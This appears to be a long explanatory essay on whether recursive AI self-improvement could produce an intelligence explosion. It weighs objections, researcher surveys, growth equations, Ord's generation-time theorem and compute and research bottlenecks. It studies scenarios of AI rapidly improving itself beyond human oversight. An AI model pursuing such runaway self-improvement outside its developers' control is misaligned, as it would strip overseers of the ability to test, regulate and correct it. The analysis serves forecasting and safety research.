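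The Go example is weaker than Yudkowsky makes it sound, because a program can score any finished game instantly by applying the rules, and AI research has no equivalent. Chollet's argument also has a gap, because a language model learns from an enormous amount of what civilisation has written down and so isn't much like a child in the jungle. The system that improves AI could also be a company running thousands of copies of a model, with access to laboratories and chips, which is close to the kind of collective that Chollet says produces such advances.

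Chollet's better argument, in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, is that recursive self-improvement is real but typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* applies this to current AI. It predicts that models will become central to their own development, but that friction and repetition will increase with every agent added.

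Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks exist. He guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, but the computers for their experiments were no faster, progress might speed up only 50 times. So he and Chollet disagree mainly about how much bottlenecks would reduce a speed-up, and experiments could help to measure that.

Chollet also claimed that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice. Yudkowsky's counterexample is world economic output, which has grown roughly exponentially for a long time. The example refutes the general claim, but the economy grows by only a few percent a year, too slowly to count as an explosion.

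### Walsh's six reasons

The computer scientist Toby Walsh thinks machines may well become superhuman, but that people might have to do much of the work. His article "The Singularity May Never Be Near", which *AI Magazine* published in 2017, gives six reasons why runaway self-improvement might not happen.

One objection is that speed alone doesn't make a mind more intelligent, as with Vinge's fast-thinking dog. This doesn't affect Chalmers's argument, because he treated speed and intelligence as separate from the start. It has more force against forecasts that rely on huge numbers of fast AI workers, but only if those workers are more like dogs than competent researchers. A good chemist with a thousand years to think would probably produce plenty of science.

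Walsh also objects that nothing makes human intelligence a special tipping point. That's true, but the argument doesn't depend on its being special. The human level matters because humans design AI now, and a machine that is better at designing AI can take over the work. Chalmers adds that a system well below the human level could in principle start the loop, if it were good enough at improving itself.

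Walsh's strongest point is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how you do it. A student can be excellent at algebra without knowing how to teach it. The proportionality thesis is meant to fill this same gap in Good's argument. AI developers can test it directly by giving successive models real AI research to do.

Two more of his reasons are diminishing returns and fundamental limits to intelligence. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach such a limit. That's a good reason to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level, but it leaves open how far beyond that level a self-improving machine could get.

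The last reason comes from the theory of computation. For some problems, each additional item doubles the work, so a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time (2¹⁰ = 1,024). No rate of self-improvement removes that obstacle. But people rarely need exact answers to such problems. AlphaZero plays superhuman chess without having solved chess, and a machine could design a better successor without finding the best possible one.

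### Is intelligence one quantity?

Good compares machines as if each had a definite amount of intelligence. After a 2009 talk by Chalmers, the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. His 2010 paper does define them, but mostly by assuming that intelligence can be measured and compared.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the assumption that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. They expect AI to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same field. A single score requires deciding how much each ability counts, and equally reasonable weightings will rank the same systems differently. They point out that without a single scale, intelligence can't be what grows exponentially.

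They are right about this, but Chalmers had already shown how to make the argument without appealing to intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more still. Programming might be such an ability. The argument also needs a link between that ability and something people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If both conditions hold, the ability grows explosively, and so does scientific reasoning.

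This version of the argument supports a weaker conclusion. Chalmers himself found it more plausible that an explosion in design ability would bring one in science than one in happiness. "Strange" intelligence could also make the loop uneven. If a machine is superhuman at coding but poor at choosing experiments, the loop runs only as fast as whoever chooses them. The objection then becomes a claim about bottlenecks, which people can test.

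### What events have changed

The objections dispute different parts of the argument, and events have affected them very unevenly.

| Objection | What it disputes | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better machines can keep coming without adding up to much | The logic, if Good's stated premises are all there is | Correct; the argument needs a further premise about the size of the gains |
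| Intelligence is not one quantity | The terms of the argument | Correct, but a version about specific abilities survives |
| Gains shrink, or bottlenecks absorb them | A premise that evidence can settle | Open |
| Skill at tasks is not skill at improving AI | A premise that evidence can settle | Open, and developers can test it |
| Physics and mathematics set limits | The premise that no limit comes early | The limits are real, but nobody has shown that they come early |
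| AI is too narrow to get near the human level | The premise that people will build such a machine | Much weaker |

In 2017 Chollet could still describe AI as specialised in "extremely narrow tasks" such as playing Go. Since then, single models have learned to write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation. Chollet also designed ARC, a series of tests that measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reported that OpenAI's o3 model barely reached 1–2% on the second version. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the tests, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 95.8%.

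That result is strong evidence against the charge of narrowness but barely weakens Chollet's argument about bottlenecks. In a January 2025 post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Chollet had written that passing the first version of the test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but reveals little about how close a system is to the human level.

Douglas Hofstadter is the best-known sceptic to change his mind. In 1979 he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. The chess computer Deep Blue, which had none, beat the world champion in 1997. In 2005, according to Chalmers, Hofstadter still doubted forecasts that human-level AI was only decades away. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that recent AI systems had shaken some of his core beliefs and that he now expected machines to eclipse humans soon.

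Hofstadter changed his mind about whether and when machines will match people. That gives no new reason to think that each generation of machines will improve on the last by a comparable amount, so someone could accept his new view and still agree with Thorstad.

Sceptics have also overstated their case. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) says that every experiment designed to test self-improvement has produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off. The Darwin Gödel Machine was already a counterexample, since its gains came over 80 rounds. But its language model never changed, so the paper's claim that no system has shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement is easier to defend.

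### What AI researchers think of the argument

Surveys have asked AI researchers about a modern version of Good's argument. Respondents judge how likely it is that, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

The first results, published in 2017, came from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Of those who answered, 12% called the argument quite likely to be broadly correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. About half therefore rated its chances as even or better.

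*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) appears to contain the latest published repeat of the question, which 299 researchers answered in a 2023 survey. The median answer was "about even" (a 41–60% chance), as in 2016 and 2022. In answer to a related question, the median researcher put the chance of explosive progress at 20% within two years of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and at 80% within thirty years.

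*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats these numbers as support, though not definitive, for the possibility of rapidly accelerating growth. The survey paper concludes that the median researcher doesn't expect such an acceleration overall but gives it substantial credence. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and the paper warns that AI researchers aren't known to be good forecasters.

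Like Hofstadter, the researchers came to expect capable machines much sooner. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their expected date for human-level performance moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on how the question was worded, but their median view of the explosion argument did not change.

More recent evidence is thinner and isn't based on the same question. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research, though they disagreed widely about when and how fast it would happen. The sample isn't representative, since Field and colleagues interviewed only 25 of the 182 people they invited and partly sought out those who had written about the subject.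 Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who see unreleased systems first but whose careers, and often finances, depend on them.

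## Under what conditions would self-improvement run away?

In the simplest mathematical model, self-improvement runs away if each 1% rise in AI capability speeds up progress by more than 1%. This model leaves out how long each round of improvement takes, which also affects whether capability could then reach infinity in a finite time.

That model is the equation

dA/dt = k × A^r.

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall speed. The exponent r describes the feedback: if A doubles, progress becomes 2^r times as fast. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is roughly the claim that r is at least 1.

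The table starts with A = 1 and k = 1 per year and follows three values of r.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 18 months | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

With r = 1, growth is exponential, so A rises by the same percentage every year. With r = 0.5, A keeps rising but the percentage falls, halving by the time A reaches 4. With r = 1.5, the percentage rises, doubling by the time A reaches 4. The first doubling of A then takes about seven months and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

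The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that an exponent of only 2 was enough to produce a singularity. In fact any exponent above 1 is enough, as Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed by solving the equation exactly. If r = 1 + 1/n, then

A = (n / (n − t))^n,

which becomes infinite after n years. An exponent of 1.5 gives two years, 1.1 gives ten years and 1.01 gives a century.

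The speed k affects when the singularity happens, but not whether it happens. Doubling k halves the wait. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a company that moves some of its AI researchers from improving AI to making it safe. In the model, moving a constant share of them, even 90%, only delays the singularity. To prevent it, the share has to keep growing. In the paper's example, it has to reach 47% when the AI is ten times as capable as at the start, and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable.

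Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity. Moravec found that if progress is proportional to A × (1 + log A), which rises only slightly faster than A, then A reaches 5.6 after one year, 595 after two and about 190 million after three, but never becomes infinite. Kurzweil thought an equation of this kind more plausible than one with an exponent above 1, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Toby Ord suggests in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such growth might arise if progress depends on the number of AI researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, and productivity rises with the logarithm of their number as they learn from one another. A slight increase in the difficulty of research would be enough to prevent this pattern of growth.

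### A loop that takes time

The equation assumes that every improvement starts helping with research immediately. In practice, somebody has to train, test and deploy a new model first. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one turn of the loop takes, borrowing the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

Suppose r is still 1.5 but a new model arrives only every six months. Until then, research continues at the pace the old model allows, so each turn adds half of A^1.5. The first turn takes A from 1 to 1.5. The next adds 0.5 × 1.5^1.5 ≈ 0.9. At six-month intervals, A goes

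1 → 1.5 → 2.4 → 4.3 → 8.8.

After two years, when the continuous version reaches infinity, A is only 8.8. It keeps accelerating, reaching about 4,100 after four years and 25 million after five. But it never becomes infinite, because by any date the loop has run only a finite number of times and each run has added a finite amount. Even with a new model every month, A would be about 67 after two years.

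Larger gains per turn don't change this. Ord considers a loop in which each turn adds e^A. The gains grow enormously fast, but A is still finite on every date. He concludes that growth faster than exponential never produces a singularity in a model with a fixed generation time, but always does in the simple equation.

Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different model, in which progress is continuous but each advance takes a fixed time to reach the AI workforce. Any delay, however short, prevents the singularity. With a three-month delay and their example values, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If A were 10 once growth had settled into this pattern, it would be about 100 after 6.4 months, 10,000 after 12.8 months and 100 million after 19.2 months. Their proof covers only systems in which all the feedback from AI labour is delayed, so a system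 in which some feedback is immediate might behave differently.

Doubling time differs from generation time because it also depends on how much each generation adds. In the six-month example, the doubling time falls from about ten months at the start to about 24 days in the fifth year, while each generation still takes six months. Someone who tracked only the doubling time might conclude that a singularity was close.

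### Ord's theorem

For capability to become infinite by a finite date, the loop has to turn infinitely many times before then. Let Tₙ be the time the nth turn takes and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Ord proved that

A has a singularity if and only if Σ Tₙ is finite and Σ ΔAₙ is infinite.

The generation times must add up to a finite total, while the gains must add up without limit. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many generations. When both conditions hold, infinitely many generations finish by a finite date, and A passes every level before then.

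Ord calls the requirement on the times the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps. It isn't enough for the generation times to approach zero, because they have to do so quickly. Suppose the first turn takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on. After ten years the loop has turned about 12,000 times and each turn takes about 43 minutes, but the sum

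1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. With the same generation times of 1/n years, Ord lets every turn multiply A by 2^A, and there is still no singularity. He then shortens the nth turn slightly, to 1/n^1.01 years, and has it add only 1/n to A. The generation times now add up to about 101 years, and A becomes infinite at the end of that time, even though each turn adds less than the one before.

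Ord's simplest example of a loop that meets both conditions comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. It works like the chip-designer example, except that the first doubling takes two years instead of 18 months, so the singularity comes after

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

In Solomonoff's model, from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), spending on computers adds artificial computer scientists, and a larger community of scientists makes computers cheaper faster. The cost of computing power was halving every four years, and he expected it to halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. If each year's spending would initially buy the equivalent of the whole human community, the community becomes infinite after about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21.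 Solomonoff took such infinities as a sign that the equations stop being valid. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case, and compared the effect to receiving a century of inventions in one year.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models knowledge instead of money, and assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people produce knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed follows ordinary Moore's law. If computers produce it at a rate proportional to their speed, there is a singularity. Moravec worried that the multiplying assumption was too optimistic, since new ideas often make old ones obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. If total computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential and there is no singularity. If it grows as the square of knowledge, for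 instance because knowledge increases both the speed and the number of computers, the singularity returns.

### How short can a generation get?

All of these singularities require generation times to shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. He seems right, because even an enormously capable AI would need some time to run the computations that produce its successor. His argument holds for any minimum generation time, even one minute. But a loop that substantially improved AI every minute would be almost as alarming as a singularity, so in practice the length of the minimum matters more than whether one exists.

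Generation times vary widely between loops. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades. Improving how the next model is trained takes months, and rewriting the software around an existing model can take seconds. Ord argues that the fastest loops soon run out of improvements because they change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrote the code around a fixed language model, is one such loop.

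Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, identify training runs, which can take three months or more, as the most important slow step. They say developers could get around it by continuing to improve the same model after its main training, or by training more efficiently to reach a given level of capability sooner, but that it is unclear how far either could go. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next one arrive sooner. A more capable system could even take longer to check.

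Generation times are one of the easier parts of the problem to investigate, because companies know their own. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report these times, especially for the main training run and for the later stage that uses verifiable rewards.

### How economists derive r

Economists usually start from a 1995 model of research by Charles Jones. Applied to AI, it is

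dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β),

where A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well research divides among more people. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^λ, and λ is usually at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage improvement that a team of fixed size can make in a year falls by a factor of 2^β.

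If the number of researchers stays the same, r is 1 − β, which is less than 1, and growth slows down. But once AI can do the research, better software means more researchers. On a fixed stock of chips C, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many of them, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β),

which is the original growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers help more than the harder ideas hurt.

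Suppose λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5. When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies progress by 2^0.75 ≈ 1.68 and the harder ideas divide it by 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41, so the percentage growth rate rises by 19%. The exponent r is 1.25. If β were 1 instead, each doubling would cut the growth rate by 16% and r would be 0.75.

Solomonoff gave a reason to doubt the usual limit on λ. In an afterthought to his paper, he argued that the parts of one large machine could share ideas in full detail, while human scientists have to put them into words. A machine n times as large might then produce much more than n times as much science.

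*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) generalises this calculation by treating r as the sum of several feedback loops. In the basic model, existing software affects further progress directly, which adds 1 − β to r, and through AI labour, which adds λ. A loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, where a link's strength is the percentage change in its output when its input changes by 1%. If 1% more efficient software raised useful research labour by only 0.5%, perhaps because the AI is poor at choosing experiments, AI labour would add 0.375 in the example with λ = 0.75. r would then fall from 1.25 to 0.875, and self-improvement would fade instead of accelerating.

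The links can also weaken as people, chips or data run short, so an exponent that is above 1 today may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "self-sustaining acceleration", which needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power, from an "intelligence explosion", in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. Good's original use of "intelligence explosion" didn't require capabilities to become infinite.

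Higher economic output can add another feedback loop by paying for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop alongside the technological one. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if neither would do so alone.

Other researchers use the letter r for λ/β, which can be confusing. Both versions pass 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they differ. In the first example, Ord's r is 1.25 and the ratio is 1.5. The ratio is popular because past data can give an estimate of it. Under Jones's equation, software improves at a steady percentage rate only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, which means that

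λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

The conventional model in Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* compares how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown with how fast research inputs have grown. If efficiency had grown at 30% a year while inputs grew at 20%, the ratio would be 1.5. In this model, a ratio above 1 is a sign that self-improvement would run away once AI does the research. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of the ratio between 1.2 and 1.9, with substantial uncertainty.

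Ord adds that these models describe a growing supply of AI labour rather than rising intelligence. A laboratory could run a million copies of the same AI researcher without any copy becoming smarter. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter.

### Infinity can depend on the measure

As chess ratings show, whether growth counts as exponential depends on how people measure capability. The value of r also depends on the measure. The process in the table that reaches infinity in two years has r = 1.5 when the measure is A and r = 2 when the measure is the square root of A. The date of the singularity doesn't change, because when a number grows without limit, its square root and logarithm do too.

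Other changes of measure remove the infinity. Ord's example is mean time between failures, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If a machine goes from one mistake every 100 hours to one every 1,000, and finally to none, this measure goes to infinity, while the percentage of tasks the machine gets right only rises to 100%.

He raises the same problem with the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If a model has a 5% chance of failing in each hour's worth of a task, its time horizon is about 14 hours. At 0.5% it is about 140 hours, and at zero it is infinite. But an infinite time horizon would only mean that the model is fully reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It might still be poor at learning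 from experience or having original ideas, and another model might solve much harder problems.

An infinite time horizon wouldn't by itself shorten the improvement loop, because time horizon measures how long a task a model can handle, not how fast the model works. Unlimited effective compute might still leave AI weak in fields where nobody has an automatic way to check answers. A forecast that some quantity will become infinite therefore needs an explanation of what the AI could then do.

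### The phases of an explosion

If generation times have a minimum, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times shrink, so growth accelerates.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and capability grows exponentially again, but at machine speed.
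4. Improvements run out and capability levels off.

Suppose each round of self-improvement doubles capability. The first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes a quarter less time than the one before. With no minimum time per round, the rounds would add up to 48 months, and the singularity would come at the end of the fourth year. With a minimum of one month, the acceleration ends after about 44 months, when nine doublings have raised capability to 512 times its starting level. Capability then doubles every month and grows about 4,000-fold over the following year, so people living through that year might not notice that the minimum had prevented a singularity.

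Ord's third phase depends on each turn improving capability by the same percentage. If each turn added only a fixed amount, growth would be linear once generation time reached its minimum. The height of the plateau is also uncertain and could differ greatly from one explosion to another. Growth might stop because of limits on intelligence itself, or much earlier because of the kind of chip, the design of neural networks, missing training data or shortcomings of the AI that started the process.

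### Can anyone tell in advance?

No measurement over a finite period can show whether growth will reach infinity, unless the form of the equation is already known. Both of Ord's conditions depend on what happens later, and slow progress now can give way to faster progress, or the reverse. In his example, monthly growth rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. If they continue to rise in this way, A grows very fast but has no singularity. In Moravec's more extreme example, the curve that never reaches infinity is at 32 after 18 months, while the curve that reaches infinity at 24 months is only at 16.

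A curve that fits past data well can still give a wrong forecast. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population figures, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow later in the 1960s, and that date has now passed.

Finding out whether growth is accelerating at all is easier, but it also takes time. Li and colleagues imagined an observer who sees every improvement, knows the starting pace and only has to distinguish steady growth from one particular kind of acceleration, with at most a 5% chance of error. In their example, the explosion takes about a year and a half. If progress comes in steps of 1%, the observer needs 130 steps, which take 6.6 months on average and leave about ten months before the explosion. If each step doubles capability, the observer needs nine steps and has less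 than two months left on average. Real observers know much less than this one. Ord thinks measurements of r are still useful evidence, as are how r is changing and how far generation times can fall.

A company or government that waited for proof of a runaway might also be unprepared for very fast progress without one. Ord points out that AI could make research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, so that a decade of progress happened every year. Even growth with steeply diminishing returns would then be dramatic. At ten times the speed, the r = 0.5 process in the table reaches 36 after one year, while the r = 1.5 process at its original speed reaches only 4. The faster r = 0.5 process stays ahead until both reach 100 after about 1.8 years. People would have a tenth of the usual time to test, regulate and adapt to new systems, unless AI sped up that work as well.

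## Would research get too hard, or computing power too scarce?

Either could happen, and current estimates don't settle the matter. AI research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, but machines could keep improving themselves if each improvement adds enough automated researchers. A shortage of computing power for experiments is the more serious obstacle, because better software doesn't produce more chips.

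### Ideas get harder to find

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a cofounder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity was not near. They proposed a "complexity brake", writing that the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more, because closer study keeps revealing more variation (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their wider argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that this software has to come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen expected none of these by 2045.

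Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's 2005 book. Cannon (2011) gave a better reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can simulate systems they don't understand. Cannon was thinking of brain scans, but developers have since built very capable AI by training it on text, which didn't require a theory of the brain either.

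The brake could still apply to research in general. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort was rising and productivity per researcher falling wherever they looked. Jones is the economist behind the 1995 model of research. Doubling chip density at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported that chip researchers' productivity was falling by about 6.8% a year, which halves it roughly every ten years.

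Falling productivity holds back human research because the number of researchers grows slowly. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 50% more work than the one before. A team of fixed size that needs 12 months for the first doubling will need 18 months for the second, 27 for the third and about 40 for the fourth.

Now suppose AI does the research on a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. If they can divide the work perfectly, the doublings take 12, 9, 6.75 and about 5 months. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate as before, but the workforce grows faster than the work each doubling requires. If each doubling took 2.5 times as much work as the last, the AI workforce would fall behind too, and the doublings would take 12, 15, 19 and 23 months.

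### The returns to software research

Once AI does all the research, the loop accelerates if λ/β in Jones's model is above 1. Researchers call this ratio the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. The two AI examples have returns of about 1.7 and 0.76.

Chip research, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, would pass this test easily. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected to the study by Bloom and colleagues, arguing that chip density had already doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, so it was unsurprising that the next doubling needed more people. An 18-fold rise in researchers is about 4.2 doublings, which gives returns of about 6 (25 / 4.2). The returns to extra researchers alone would be lower because, as Chan and colleagues point out, the study's measure of research effort includes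 spending on equipment.

For AI software, the estimates are much closer to 1. The table includes a 2024 estimate for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and three estimates from 2025. These come from Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, both from Forethought, and Ho and Whitfill's article for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

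| Source | What it measures | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

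For the figures in the table, Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers in a field as a proxy for research effort. Chan and colleagues calculated from their central estimates that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed the work.

Counting papers is a crude method because, for example, a count of language papers misses the ideas from computer vision that language models depend on. Jones's model was also meant for economies that grow by a few percent a year, and it implies that infinitely many researchers would instantly make infinite progress.

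The main weakness is that all the data come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Chan and colleagues warn that some gains credited to better software may have depended on the extra chips, which would make the estimates too high. Ho and Whitfill tried to correct for this with figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, while computing power grew 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. Using logarithmic growth rates and giving computing power two thirds of the weight, because it takes about two thirds of the research budget, the returns are

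1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This return assumes that chips and researchers grow together. If the number of AI researchers grows while the chips stay fixed, only the researchers' one-third weight counts. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates then fall by a factor of three, and even the estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63.

Cunningham and colleagues instead asked how much each gain in capability would have to speed up research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. On their rough assumptions, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times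 as productive. Even if that estimate is right, it is only 9% per point when compounded over the 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), and 15% would have required a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is too high, but also that the gain per point is rising, so the average could understate what the newest models contribute.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers have to train models to test a new training method. If the number of AI researchers doubles and the number of chips doesn't, each researcher has half as much computing power for experiments. They might make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. With a fixed number of chips, adding researchers can keep raising research output if the elasticity is above 1, but output has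 a ceiling if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If a company responds to a 1% fall in this relative price by using 2% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. They found 2.58, so computing and researchers seemed to replace each other easily.

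They then assumed that research needs experiments close to the size of the company's biggest model. These models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. If experiments had become cheaper, that would suggest they can replace researchers, but since they became more expensive, it suggests that researchers cannot replace them. With only this assumption changed, the same data gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

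Both results rest on only 27 data points and some guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%.

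The 2026 papers haven't resolved the disagreement. Chan and colleagues say the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, which nobody knows. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI might get better at this. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, researchers would have to keep getting better at such predictions, not just be good at them, to remove the ceiling.

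There is also evidence that some software improvements help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues in which training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A laboratory that stopped adding chips might therefore find fewer improvements. But developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were looking for them, and with a fixed number of chips they would look for other kinds of methods.

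In Tadepalli's simulations, 49% of runs ended in a self-sustaining acceleration. The model counts only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out computing for experiments and training. Accounting for that bottleneck would presumably lower the figure.

Even if there is a ceiling, it could be high. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, which implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs could make software progress only about 30 times faster on today's chips. That would still be a year's progress every 12 days. In the comments, Davidson accepted an argument that this ceiling is probably too low, because the ratio of researchers to computing power has changed by orders of magnitude in the past without either becoming a hard limit. He thought the argument was weaker if progress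 depends on the number of experiments near full size.

### Steps that AI can't do

Suppose 90% of the work of building a better AI becomes 100 times faster and the other 10% doesn't speed up. A project that took 100 days now takes 10 + 0.9 = 10.9 days, about 9 times faster. Speeding up the automated part even more hardly helps, because the rest still takes 10 days. The table gives the overall speed-up for different cases.

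| Share of the work AI does | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions two parts of AI research that may be hard to speed up. Researchers have to work with ambiguous goals, and it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improves a model.

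The usual reply is that the unautomated share keeps shrinking. Tadepalli estimates the rate using METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that AI models complete half the time. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. Three doublings would cut an unautomated share of 10% to about 0.65% and raise the limit on the overall speed-up from 10 times to about 150 times. At the pace since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, this would take 13 months. But more than half of that pace came from extra computing power, so with a fixed number of chips it would take about 28 months.

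The estimate assumes that longer tasks are harder and that AI research has the same mix of long and short tasks as METR's tests. These assumptions may not hold for research judgment, because deciding to abandon a line of work might take an expert an hour and matter more than a week of coding.

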